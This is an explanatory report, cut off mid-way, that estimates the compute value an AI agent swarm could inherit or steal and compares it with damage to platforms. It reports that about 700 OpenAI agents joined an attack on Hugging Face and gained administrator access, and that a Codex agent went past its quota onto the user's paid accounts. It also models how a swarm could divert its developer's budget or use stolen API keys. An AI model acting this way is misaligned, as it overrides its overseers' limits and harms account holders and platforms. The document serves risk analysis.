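# AI-agent swarms, the value of the compute they could acquire, and attacker budgets against online platforms

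## What the question asks, and the quantities needed to answer it

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that can plan, reason and use tools to carry out a task, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents similarly, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A swarm is many AI agents that work at the same time and share information or divide work, whether or not a person arranged it. Agents run on computing power, or compute, which costs money. Anyone who knows roughly how much compute a swarm holds can therefore estimate its value in dollars and compare that with the damage the swarm does.

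The comparison became a practical matter in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another. Nobody had arranged that swarm, but Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, expects attackers to deploy "offensive agent collectives" on purpose in the near future (quoted in Axios, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*).

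### Units of compute

Companies that sell access to a model bill by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so 750 words come to about 1,000 tokens. Many models also generate hidden "reasoning" tokens before they answer, and OpenAI charges for those as output. If an agent used 9,000 reasoning tokens to produce a 750-word answer, its operator would pay for about 10,000 output tokens, plus all the tokens the agent read.

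Companies that rent out hardware bill by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. Market trackers quote prices in the same unit, as in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price in November 2026 of $5.45 per GPU-hour for the newest chips and $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023. A swarm that keeps 1,000 chips busy for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $131,000 on the newest chips or $38,000 on the older ones.

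That spread is typical, so most of the calculations here are order-of-magnitude estimates, which aim only for the nearest power of ten. Both $38,000 and $131,000 are closer by ratio to $100,000 than to $10,000 or $1 million, so "about $100,000" is a fair answer whichever chips the swarm has. Errors can compound when one estimate is divided by another. If the value of the compute and the damage might each be wrong by a factor of three, their ratio might be wrong by a factor of nine. A calculated ratio of two or three therefore does not show which quantity is larger.

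### Two meanings of "worth more than the damage"

The phrase "compute worth more than the damage" can mean that the swarm's gain exceeds everyone else's loss. For example, a swarm might acquire compute worth $1 million while the people it affects lose a total of $600,000, counting the compute itself, the harm and the repairs. An economist might make the same comparison for any theft.

The same phrase can also mean that a swarm holds a large budget and does little harm with it. In that case, the relevant quantity is the gap between what the swarm could do and what it has done. A swarm that has $10 million of compute and has caused $100,000 of damage might be doing harmless work, failing at its attacks, or at an early stage of something larger. The damage figure is the same in each case, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

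An exchange between commenters on the forum post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* shows how easily people talk past each other about stolen compute. One doubted that the theft of even millions of dollars' worth would have much effect, because the sum is so small for a leading AI lab. Another replied that what matters is whether the compute is used to commit crimes, even if the lab doesn't miss it. Both could be right, since the first was considering the owner's loss and the second how the compute is used.

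Lawful swarms show the difference between the two meanings most clearly. One software developer's 100 coding agents ran up a $1.3 million bill in a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is a large budget by the standards of most online crime, but it paid for writing software. The compute was certainly worth more than any damage the agents did, but that isn't evidence that the swarm was dangerous.

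### The accounting

Four quantities are enough to state the first question exactly.

- G is the market value of the compute the swarm acquires. Market value here means the list price, what a member of the public would pay, which is higher than the provider's own cost.
- s is the displacement share: the fraction of that value that the compute's owner really loses, through a bill or through work not done. It runs from 0 to 1.
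- H is the harm the swarm does with the compute, such as money taken from victims or a service knocked offline.
- C is the clean-up cost: what victims and operators spend on investigating, repairing and notifying.

Damage, D, means all losses to everyone other than the attacker. It is the sum of the owner's loss, the harm and the clean-up:

D = sG + H + C

The compute is worth more than the damage when G is greater than D. Putting the formula for D into that condition and moving the sG term to the other side gives:

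H + C < (1 − s)G

The right-hand side is the part of the compute's value that the swarm gained and no owner lost. Harm and clean-up together must not exceed this amount, which shrinks as s grows.

The closest published basis for this sum is *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues. It separates the criminal's revenue from three kinds of cost to society: direct losses to victims, indirect losses to society at large, and the cost of defences. Defences include spam filters and antivirus software, which people pay for whether or not a particular attack happens. An estimate of D for a single attack should exclude these standing costs, since the attack did not cause them, but an estimate for a whole category of abuse over a year, such as all spam, would miss much of the burden without them. An estimator has to specify which of the two they are measuring,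 because the answers can differ greatly.

Estimating s, which is a fraction of G, means asking what the owner would otherwise have done with the machines. The owner's wealth doesn't affect it. If a swarm takes $2 million of compute that a lab would have used to train a model, the lab loses the full $2 million of work, and s is 1. The doubtful forum commenter may well be right that a large lab would shrug off such a loss, but s would still be 1.

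C is the easiest term to leave out, and it can be the largest. OpenAI told a security conference that it had spent 3 million GPU-hours investigating the July attack. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that infrastructure experts valued that compute at $4 million to $15 million. Forlini adds that OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget and spent nothing extra. In that case, the cost is the research OpenAI gave up. An estimator should count this cost once, under C, and not again as displacement. OpenAI's spending belongs in D only because the attacker is defined here as the swarm, not the company that built the agents.

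### Three cases and a fourth that resembles the first

The examples below differ only in the source of the compute. They all use the same invented figures: compute worth $100,000, harm of $20,000 and clean-up costs of $30,000.

Take first a swarm that runs on somebody else's cloud account, so that the account holder gets the bill. The owner loses the whole value, s is 1, and damage is $100,000 + $20,000 + $30,000 = $150,000. No choice of figures can reverse the result. With s at 1 the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and harm and clean-up cannot be less than zero. G can never exceed D. (The count takes losses gross. The cloud provider may earn a profit on the stolen hours, but that profit does not reduce what the account holder has lost.)

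The criminal case of Charles Parks comes close to this pattern. In 2021 he defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million in computing services and used them to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. If the providers could have sold those hours to paying customers, s was 1 and the damage was at least $3.5 million before any clean-up costs. If some of the machines would have stood idle, s was lower and the providers lost less. G overstates what Parks gained, because he turned each dollar's worth of compute into less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency.

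G exceeds D most easily when the compute is idle or free. A swarm might run on machines that would otherwise have done nothing overnight, or on free trial credits that the provider had already written off. The owner still pays for some electricity and wear, so s is slightly above 0. At s = 0.05, damage is $5,000 + $20,000 + $30,000 = $55,000, and the compute is worth nearly twice that. The result holds only while harm and clean-up together stay under $95,000, and one expensive investigation would push them past that limit.

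When the swarm buys compute with lawful money, s = 0, because the seller has received the full price and lost nothing. Damage (D) is then just H + C, or $50,000. G is twice D, but the swarm has made no net gain because it paid $100,000 for the compute. The first question is therefore of little use for bought compute, and the better one to ask is the second, how much of the budget goes to harm.

When a swarm buys compute with money taken by fraud, the seller loses nothing, as in the lawful case, but someone else still bears a loss, as with stolen compute. Suppose the swarm tricks people out of $100,000 and rents chips with it. The chip owner is paid in full, so s is 0. But the victims lose $100,000, which raises H from $20,000 to $120,000. Damage is again $150,000. Anderson and colleagues treat phishing, the theft of account details by deceptive messages, in the same way, counting the money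 withdrawn from victims' accounts as both criminal revenue and a direct loss. Victims then lose more time and money putting their accounts right. Anderson and colleagues concluded that, in practice, criminal revenue is significantly lower than direct losses alone.

| Source of the compute | s | H | C | D | G/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen, owner fully billed | 1 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 | 0.67 |
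| Idle or free | 0.05 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 | 1.8 |
| Bought with lawful money | 0 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 2.0 |
| Bought with money taken by fraud | 0 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 | 0.67 |

A real swarm would probably draw on several sources, so its displacement share is the average of their shares, weighted by value. If 60 percent of the compute is idle (s = 0.05) and 40 percent is billed to someone (s = 1), the average is 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43. On $1 million of compute, G would exceed D only if harm and clean-up total less than $570,000.

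### Leverage

The ratio G/D compares everything the swarm holds with all the damage it does. An attack on one platform uses only part of those holdings, called the attack budget. Leverage is the damage from that attack divided by the attack budget.

G/D and leverage can both be high at once. For example, a swarm with $10 million of lawfully bought compute might spend $10,000 of it attacking one platform and cause $1 million of damage there, while the rest of the compute does ordinary work. G/D is 10, so the compute is worth ten times the damage. Leverage is 100, so each dollar spent on the attack caused $100 of damage. Quoting only G/D would make the swarm sound harmless, even though the platform lost $1 million.

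High leverage is normal in crime. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a thief who strips the lead from a church roof for a small amount of cash and leaves a repair bill in the tens of thousands. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in around $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of loss per dollar of revenue. Spammers who stay in business spend less than they take in, so the loss per dollar spent would be higher.

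Leverage figures depend heavily on what one counts as damage. Anderson and colleagues cite an official estimate that the September 2001 attacks cost no more than $500,000 to carry out. By 2008 the United States had spent over $3 trillion on defence and on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Counting all of that spending as damage gives a ratio of six million to one, but most of it reflects decisions the government made after the attacks. Anderson and colleagues use the example to argue that a society can spend too much on defence.

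Leverage is the quantity a platform's defender needs to know, because the defender cannot control how much compute exists but can make an attack more expensive or reduce its effects. In the example above, a control that raised the cost of the same attack from $10,000 to $50,000 would cut leverage from 100 to 20. The blogger dyb, in *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, argues that defenders should judge every control by the factor by which it raises the attacker's costs, and that they can calculate this factor using tokens because AI companies meter and price them. dyb concedes that researchers have published almost no such factors for real defences, so for now a defender has to estimate them.

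G/D is more useful for studying catastrophic risk, because a high value means the swarm's resources far exceed the harm it has done so far. But the ratio should be reported with the totals, since it doesn't show scale. A swarm with $100 of compute and $10 of damage has the same G/D as one with $1 billion and $100 million, though only the second is large enough to concern governments. Researchers who study extreme risks tend to ask about totals directly. The pilot survey behind GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covered computer worms, which are programs that spread themselves from machine to machine. Experts and forecasters estimated the probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made elite hacking ability widely available.

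### The order of the steps

The estimate starts with the price of compute, since every later figure depends on it. The next steps are to estimate how much compute a swarm could inherit from its developer or steal, and whether it could then earn enough to buy more and grow. Those steps give G and some idea of s. The harm and clean-up terms come from past spam and flooding and, separately, from past break-ins, because their costs are very different. The attack on Hugging Face provides a worked example with real figures. The final steps are to set an attack budget for a single platform, compare it with the likely damage, and judge how reliable the answer is.

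## Putting a dollar value on a swarm's compute

There are two ways to price a swarm's compute. The bottom-up method starts from the agents and counts the tokens they process:

value = agents × hours × tokens per agent-hour × price per token

The top-down method starts from the hardware and ignores what the agents do with it:

value = chips × hours × rental price per GPU-hour

An estimator rarely has good figures for both methods, but trying both is still worthwhile because they rely on different data and so tend to go wrong in different ways. If the two results are within a factor of about three of each other, the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude.

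### Bottom-up: the bill for 100 coding agents

The best public data for the bottom-up method come from the $1.3 million monthly bill mentioned earlier, which belonged to Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI employee who created the open-source project OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that in the 30 days to mid-May 2026, roughly 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made 7.6 million requests and processed 603 billion tokens, at a cost of $1,305,088.81. They reviewed code changes, looked for security flaws, merged duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes for a team of three people.

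The bill works out to about $2.16 per million tokens, or about $13,000 per agent-month. Running 100 agents around the clock for 30 days amounts to 72,000 agent-hours, which cost about $18 each. On average, an agent processed 8.4 million tokens per hour and made a request every 34 seconds.

The same rates can be used to price a swarm of a different size. For example, 1,000 similar agents running for a week would use 168,000 agent-hours and 1.4 trillion tokens. At $2.16 per million tokens, that comes to about $3 million.

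Much of this cost was for speed. Steinberger used Codex's "Fast Mode", which costs more but gives quicker answers, and he said that turning it off would have cut the bill to around $300,000. That is $0.50 per million tokens, $3,000 per agent-month and about $4 per agent-hour, or $700,000 for the 1,000-agent week. The hourly figure assumes that each agent would still have processed 8.4 million tokens an hour. Slower agents would probably have processed fewer, and so cost less per hour.

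Even $2.16 per million tokens may look low next to the list price of a leading model. It is low because an agent sends its whole working history to the model with every request, so most of the input is text the model has already processed. Providers cache the results of that processing and charge much less for cached tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports that over 95 percent of the input came from the cache.

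Suppose, for illustration, that a provider charges $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. If 1 percent of the tokens are output and 95 percent of the input is cached, the average price is about $1.02 per million. Without a cache, it would be $5.25. Applying the $30 output price to every token would overstate the value about thirty-fold, an easy mistake to make because people often quote output prices.

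Steinberger's agents may be a poor guide to other swarms, for several reasons:

- He didn't pay the bill. OpenAI did, and he described the spending as research into how people would build software if token costs were no constraint. A swarm with a limited budget would probably be more frugal.
- His usage was extreme. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month, whereas his team spent about $435,000 per person.
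- The requests were long, at about 79,000 tokens each. An agent that writes short messages would use far fewer tokens per hour, while one that searches through large amounts of code might use as many.
- The count of 100 agents is approximate, and some of them may have been idle for part of the month. If only half were working at any moment, a busy agent-hour cost $36 in Fast Mode.

The cost per token is therefore more reliable than the cost per agent-hour. If a swarm's token use is available from logs or bills, an estimator should start from that and ignore the number of agents.

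### Top-down: what the chips would cost to rent

A chip's quoted rental price depends on its model, who rents it out and how the price was measured. The most widely quoted price is for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. In October 2026 it rented for $2.74 per GPU-hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips cost much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300 at the end of November.

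Those two prices are nearly double the $5.45 median that Sarı reports for the newest chips in the same month. One likely reason is that Sarı's group includes cheaper hardware such as the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Prices also vary by seller. In September 2026, IntuitionLabs found posted prices of $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while specialist firms offered H100s from $1.99.

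Comparing these prices with Steinberger's bill also requires knowing how many agents a chip can serve at once. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this by replaying the work of real coding agents, with an average of about 27,000 input tokens per request. Adding agents to a chip raises its total output but slows each agent down, so the firm sets minimum speeds for the test. According to NVIDIA, a system must meet targets for both how soon an answer begins and how quickly the rest follows.

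The cost per agent varies widely between chips. Wccftech reports that a B300 in Nvidia's GB300 system serves 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), while the older H200 serves only 1.4. The H200 is an upgraded H100, so $2.74 an hour is a reasonable minimum for its rent. An agent-hour then costs at least $1.96 on the H200, about ten times the $0.19 it costs on the B300, even though the B300's rent is higher.

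Outsiders can't run this test on closed models such as the GPT-5.5 that Steinberger mostly used. A projection by Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, allows a rough estimate. They calculate that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 57.5 agents per chip, that implies 33 million chips. They also estimate that the same hardware, running today's most capable models, would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so this is equivalent to 33 million to 167 million agents, or between one and five per chip. (The calculation holds only if Li and Bye used a figure close to 57.5 for DeepSeek.)

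At one to five agents per chip, Steinberger's fleet would need 20 to 100 B300s. Renting them for 720 hours, or 14,400 to 72,000 GPU-hours, would cost between $156,000 and $781,000.

### How far the two methods differ

| Method | 100 agents for 30 days | Per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, Fast Mode | $1.3 million | $18 |
| Bottom-up, standard speed | $300,000 | $4 |
| Top-down, leading model on B300s | $156,000–$781,000 | $2–$11 |
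| Top-down, DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | at least $141,000 | $2 |
| Top-down, DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s | $14,000 | $0.19 |

For a leading model at standard speed, the methods agree, since the $300,000 bill lies inside the top-down range. That is reassuring, though an estimate could easily fall within a range that spans a factor of five. The Fast Mode bill is 1.7 times the top of the range, which is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI provides the extra speed by putting fewer agents on each chip and charges a premium for it.

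The large gap, between Steinberger's bill and DeepSeek on new chips, is a factor of about 20 at standard speed and nearly 100 in Fast Mode. Most of it probably comes from the choice of model, since a leading model takes more computation per token and its developer can charge for quality that others can't match. Some of the rest comes from the workload, because Steinberger's requests were about three times as long as those in the benchmark, and longer requests take up more of a chip's memory. Idle time narrows the gap, because someone who rents a chip pays for every hour, busy or not, while a customer who buys tokens pays only for what the agents use. A swarm that keeps its rented chips only half occupied pays twice as much per agent as the table shows.

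The choice of method depends on where the model runs. If a swarm uses a company's model through its API (the interface through which outside software sends requests, billed by the token), the bottom-up method is better, because the provider records the number of tokens and the price. If a swarm runs an open-weight model on rented or stolen machines, there may be no token records, which leaves only the top-down method. The estimator then first needs to know which chips the swarm has, because treating every chip as one agent would understate the size of a DeepSeek swarm on B300s by a factor of 57.5.

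### Four prices for the same compute

Both methods give roughly what a member of the public would pay. That is the wrong price for some purposes, and the alternatives can be at least 25 times lower. Steinberger's 603 billion tokens, which come to $300,000 at standard-speed prices, are an example of the difference.

At **list price**, the compute is worth $300,000. This is the right figure for G, the market value of what a swarm acquires, and for a customer's loss when a swarm uses their account, since the customer is billed at list price. It is also the easiest figure to check.

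**Provider's cost** is what the same compute costs OpenAI. Forlini cites a December 2025 report in The Information that OpenAI earned a 70 percent margin over its compute costs, up from 52 percent a year earlier. At a 70 percent margin, OpenAI spends 30 cents of each dollar of sales on compute, so the provider's cost is about $90,000. At the earlier margin, it would have been $144,000. The 70 percent figure is a year old and averaged over all of OpenAI's sales, so it may not apply to any particular model.

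If a swarm runs on its developer's own machines and the developer must pay for extra capacity to replace what the swarm took, the right value for that compute is the provider's cost. The displacement share, s, is then about 0.3. If the developer turned away paying customers instead, it lost the full list price and s is 1. The infrastructure experts who valued OpenAI's 3 million GPU-hours of investigation also used internal costs, so their figure was far below the API price for similar work.

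The company that supplies a model often rents its chips from another company that also takes a margin. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that owning and running a GB300 system costs $2.60 to $2.90 per GPU-hour in use. That is about a quarter of the $10.85 rental price, although the estimate is rough and large customers with long contracts pay less than the market price. An estimator has to specify whose cost they mean, because the chip owner's cost could be a small fraction of what OpenAI pays.

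**Resale price** is what a thief could get by selling the compute. Good data on sales are scarce, but lawful discounts suggest an upper limit. Tom's Hardware reports that a $200 monthly Codex subscription provides $5,000 to $6,000 of use at API prices. At that rate, 50 to 60 subscriptions, costing $10,000 to $12,000, would provide the equivalent of Steinberger's $300,000. Few buyers would pay more than that for stolen access that might stop working at any moment. The limit is approximate, because subscriptions have usage caps, a provider can close accounts that break its rules, and a buyer who wants to do something the provider forbids might pay extra. Resale price is the right measure for estimating a thief's income or the cash a swarm could raise by selling its compute.

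**What the compute could achieve** is the hardest to estimate and has no fixed relation to the other three. One approach is to estimate the cost of hiring people to do the same work. A reader of Tom's Hardware objected that Steinberger's spending of $15.6 million a year could hire 70 senior engineers, which implies about $18,600 per engineer per month. At that rate, the 100 agents' month of compute was worth $930,000 if they did the work of 50 engineers, but only $93,000, less than a third of its list price, if they did the work of five. Li and Bye point out that agents work much faster than people but that the quality varies. The true value could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

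| Price | Value of 603 billion tokens | Use it for |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $300,000 | Market value acquired (G); a customer's loss |
| Provider's cost | $90,000 | A developer's cost of replacing its own compute |
| Resale price | $10,000–$12,000 at most | A thief's income |
| What it could achieve | $93,000–$930,000, for the work of 5 to 50 engineers | How dangerous or useful the swarm could be |

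The most common error is to mix these prices in one comparison. If a journalist compares the resale price of stolen compute with the victim's bill at list price, the theft seems to destroy 96 percent of the compute's value. That may be fair for a thief who resells the compute, but a swarm may steal compute to use it. It then gets the value of whatever it achieves with the compute, which could exceed the list price.

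### How quickly the figures age

Any estimate of what a given level of AI ability costs will be out of date within months. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated how the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games changed over time. It fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

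The rate at which costs fall varies with the task and over time. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. They fell fastest, 75-fold a year, when a level of performance was new, but the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down.

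Other researchers have found both slower and faster declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of about 3-fold and 24-fold a year on two mathematics benchmarks, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold for token prices. Benchmark costs also may not carry over to real work. One reader replied to Roodman and Bye that finishing a job also takes retries, checking and human approval, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. Another wondered how much of the decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Any such subsidy matters less for valuing a swarm's compute, since the swarm would pay the subsidised price, but the decline could stop if investors stopped funding the losses.

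The effect of falling prices on a swarm's budget depends on whether the budget is fixed in dollars or in capability. If the price of a given capability falls 13-fold each year, a fixed $1 million would buy next year what $13 million buys now, and in two years what $169 million buys now. A budget fixed in capability covers a particular job, such as a month of work by 1,000 agents at today's level of skill. If that job costs $1 million now, it would cost about $77,000 in a year and about $5,900 in two.

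| Annual fall in cost | What $1 million will buy in a year, at today's prices | What a $1 million job will cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $3 million | $333,000 |
| 4.7-fold | $4.7 million | $213,000 |
| 13-fold | $13 million | $77,000 |
| 75-fold | $75 million | $13,000 |

The protection a platform gets from attacks being too expensive therefore weakens as the price of AI capability falls. If an attack's cost is mostly compute and the damage stays the same, a 13-fold fall in cost raises leverage 13-fold. Dollar thresholds also weaken, because a rule that ignored swarms with less than $1 million of compute would ignore far more capable swarms each year.

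The same arithmetic can update Steinberger's bill, which was between six and seven months old at the start of December 2026. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same quality of work would by then cost about a quarter as much, or $75,000 at standard speed. At the faster rate of decline for new abilities, which may suit a model released only in April, it would cost about $30,000. Neither figure applies to a swarm that always moves to the newest model, because it pays the premium for new abilities each time.

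Chip rents have not followed this decline. The median rent for Sarı's newest group was $2.12 in October 2024 and more than doubled over the next two years, although the chips in the listings also changed. AI became cheaper because models and software improved and newer chips could do more per hour. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An estimate of agents per chip therefore goes out of date too, and someone who updates only the rent will undercount the agents.

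Where rents go next is unclear. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them, which would push rents up. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of servers late in 2026. EconoTimes' figures for the last week of November show B200 rents up 4.7 percent and B300 rents down 5.7 percent. Changes of that size hardly affect an order-of-magnitude estimate, but using a year-old rent might change it.

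## How much compute a swarm could inherit or steal

A swarm can inherit compute by spending the budget its developer gave it, or steal compute by using somebody else's paid account with an AI company or by taking over machines and running a model on them. These routes can yield similar amounts of compute per day, but some last for hours and others for months, so an estimate of the total needs both the daily amount and the duration.

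### Inherited compute

Agents working inside a company already have compute because the company has set aside a budget for their task, and that budget can be large. According to the *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to verify. Peter Steinberger's 100 coding agents used about $43,500 of compute a day in Fast Mode, or $10,000 at standard speed. A company running 10,000 such agents at standard speed would use $1 million of compute a day at list price. None of the thefts described below came close to $1 million in a day.

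Only the part that the agents divert from their task is at the swarm's disposal:

inherited compute = agents × cost per agent-day × share diverted × days until someone stops the run

An agent-day is one agent working for 24 hours, which at Steinberger's rates costs $100 at standard speed and $435 in Fast Mode. If 1,000 agents at standard speed divert a tenth of their effort for five days, the swarm gets $50,000 of compute. Diverting all of it would raise that to $500,000, but the assigned work would stop and somebody would be more likely to notice.

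The displacement share is about 0.3 if the developer buys extra capacity to redo the lost work, and closer to 1 if the developer has to take that capacity from another project.

A swarm can't save this compute or take it elsewhere. The agents run on the developer's machines and have no account of their own, so when the developer stops the run, they all stop and lose any unused compute. A swarm that receives $1 million of compute a day and is shut down after six hours has had $250,000 worth. To last longer, it would need compute from outside its task, which is one reason it matters that agents in the July 2026 attack gained administrator access inside OpenAI.

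In a much smaller incident that month, an agent exceeded its budget. In the forum post *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, dev112 (2026) describes dividing a large image-analysis job among ten Codex agents, with instructions to keep working until it was done. One agent used up its subscription quota, then continued on the user's paid OpenAI and Google accounts, whose access keys were stored with the project. In one day it made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and processed 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. The user could not separate the agent's share of the Google bill from ordinary use, so the true total is higher.

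Neither company refunded the charges, but the user's loss was probably less than the bill, because the agent was doing its assigned job and produced some useful work. Its tokens cost $7.28 per million, over three times Steinberger's Fast Mode average, so an estimate at Steinberger's rate would have been too low, at $134. The agent's rate may have been higher because images that an agent analyses only once gain little from caching.

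### Stolen access to paid models

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's account to an AI company. The company bills that account for all use of the key, so anyone who steals the key can use compute that the customer pays for.

The best-documented theft happened to METR itself (METR 2026). In March 2026 attackers stole a key for publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000 at list price, or about $28,600 a day. METR normally runs large experiments and sees many odd errors, so the extra use did not stand out. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived that would have revealed the theft, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. The theft ended when METR realised that the increase didn't come from any of its evaluations, traced the source and replaced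 the credentials.

A team of three developers in Mexico lost money faster. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that in February 2026 someone used their key to run up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models in 48 hours, or about $41,200 a day. The team usually spent $180 a month. When they discovered the theft, they deleted the exposed keys and turned off access to Gemini.

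Steinberger's rates show how large a swarm these sums would support:

| Theft | Agent-days, standard speed | Agents it would keep running | Agent-days, Fast Mode | Agents it would keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key, 21 days | 6,000 | 286 | 1,380 | 66 |
| Mexican team's key, 2 days | 823 | 412 | 189 | 95 |

Neither theft would have supported as many agents as the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. This comparison converts only the value of each theft into a number of agents, since the thief who stole from the Mexican team spent much of the money on generating images.

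METR states explicitly that outside attackers, not rogue AI agents, carried out both thefts, and an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The thefts therefore show what a swarm might gain if it stole as well as human criminals do, but they are not evidence that any swarm has done so. Attacks by humans and by rogue agents may become harder to tell apart, because people who probed METR's systems in a separate campaign in May made heavy use of agents.

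METR paid nothing for the credits, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the $600,000 as commercial value rather than a direct loss. The developer that supplied the model did lose money, about $180,000 (s = 0.3) if it had a margin like OpenAI's and needed extra capacity. In that case, the compute was worth more than the total damage as long as harm and clean-up came to less than $420,000. METR's clean-up involved outside security consultants and a search for further intrusions, which could well have cost less than that. This may be a real case of G exceeding D, though only the thieves know what harm they did with the key.

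For the Mexican team, s is 1 if Google collects the whole bill. Google had offered no reduction and said that customers are responsible for securing their own keys. The team feared that even a third of the bill could bankrupt them. If Google waived the bill, the loss would fall on Google and shrink to the cost of serving the requests.

### The trade in stolen access

Some thieves resell access, and this trade can outlast any single key. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group it calls Storm-2139 was using keys stolen from several Microsoft customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes "creators" who wrote the tools, "providers" who supplied access at various prices, and "users" who generated the content, much of it sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft sued in December 2024, when the operation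 had lasted at least five months, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on.

The amount of compute the group took is unknown. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) values the stolen services only at more than $5,000, the legal threshold for the loss Microsoft had to show. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers alleged that one of the group's services had over 3,500 users and that the thefts might total millions of dollars. The email is weak evidence, because Microsoft believes that several such emails came from members of the group trying to blame one another. The case also shows that G is a poor guide to harm, since images that may have cost very little to generate could seriously harm the people depicted in them.

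Later sellers are better documented. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, describes a large grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to official AI services, often through Chinese-language marketplaces. In cases Unit 42 handled, a transfer station was using stolen keys within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim contained the theft. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, also reports a bill of nearly $1 million, which may be the same case, and a $25,000 bill to a software architect. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of recovering the money, so s is usually close to 1.

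Asking prices vary widely:

- Okta's *Free tokens for sale* found a service called Poison Claude that charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token.
- Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports a marketplace that offered more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent off.
- Rescana's *LLMjacking* reports whole stolen accounts selling for as little as $30.

METR's $600,000 of credits would have sold for $30,000 to $90,000 at Poison Claude's prices, or $240,000 to $360,000 at the marketplace's. Both ranges are above the ceiling of about 4 percent of list price estimated from lawful Codex subscriptions. One reason is that many buyers can't simply take out a subscription. Okta points to customers in China, where the leading American models are unavailable, and to people who want anonymity. A better working range for the resale price is therefore 5 to 15 percent of list price, with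 60 percent as an upper limit. The thief may receive much less, because the marketplace takes a share and sellers sometimes deliver a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

Poison Claude's operators said they pooled accounts holding free introductory credits, such as the $100 that Amazon offered new customers, so they did not need stolen keys. They had 872 active users. A swarm would need 286 new accounts every day to match the METR theft this way. Credits for startups are much larger, up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic, but companies have to apply for them. AI companies have begun to restrict this use of new accounts. Google stopped accepting its $300 welcome credit for Gemini in March 2026, and a month later Anthropic said it would check the identity documents of some new customers.

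### Hijacked machines

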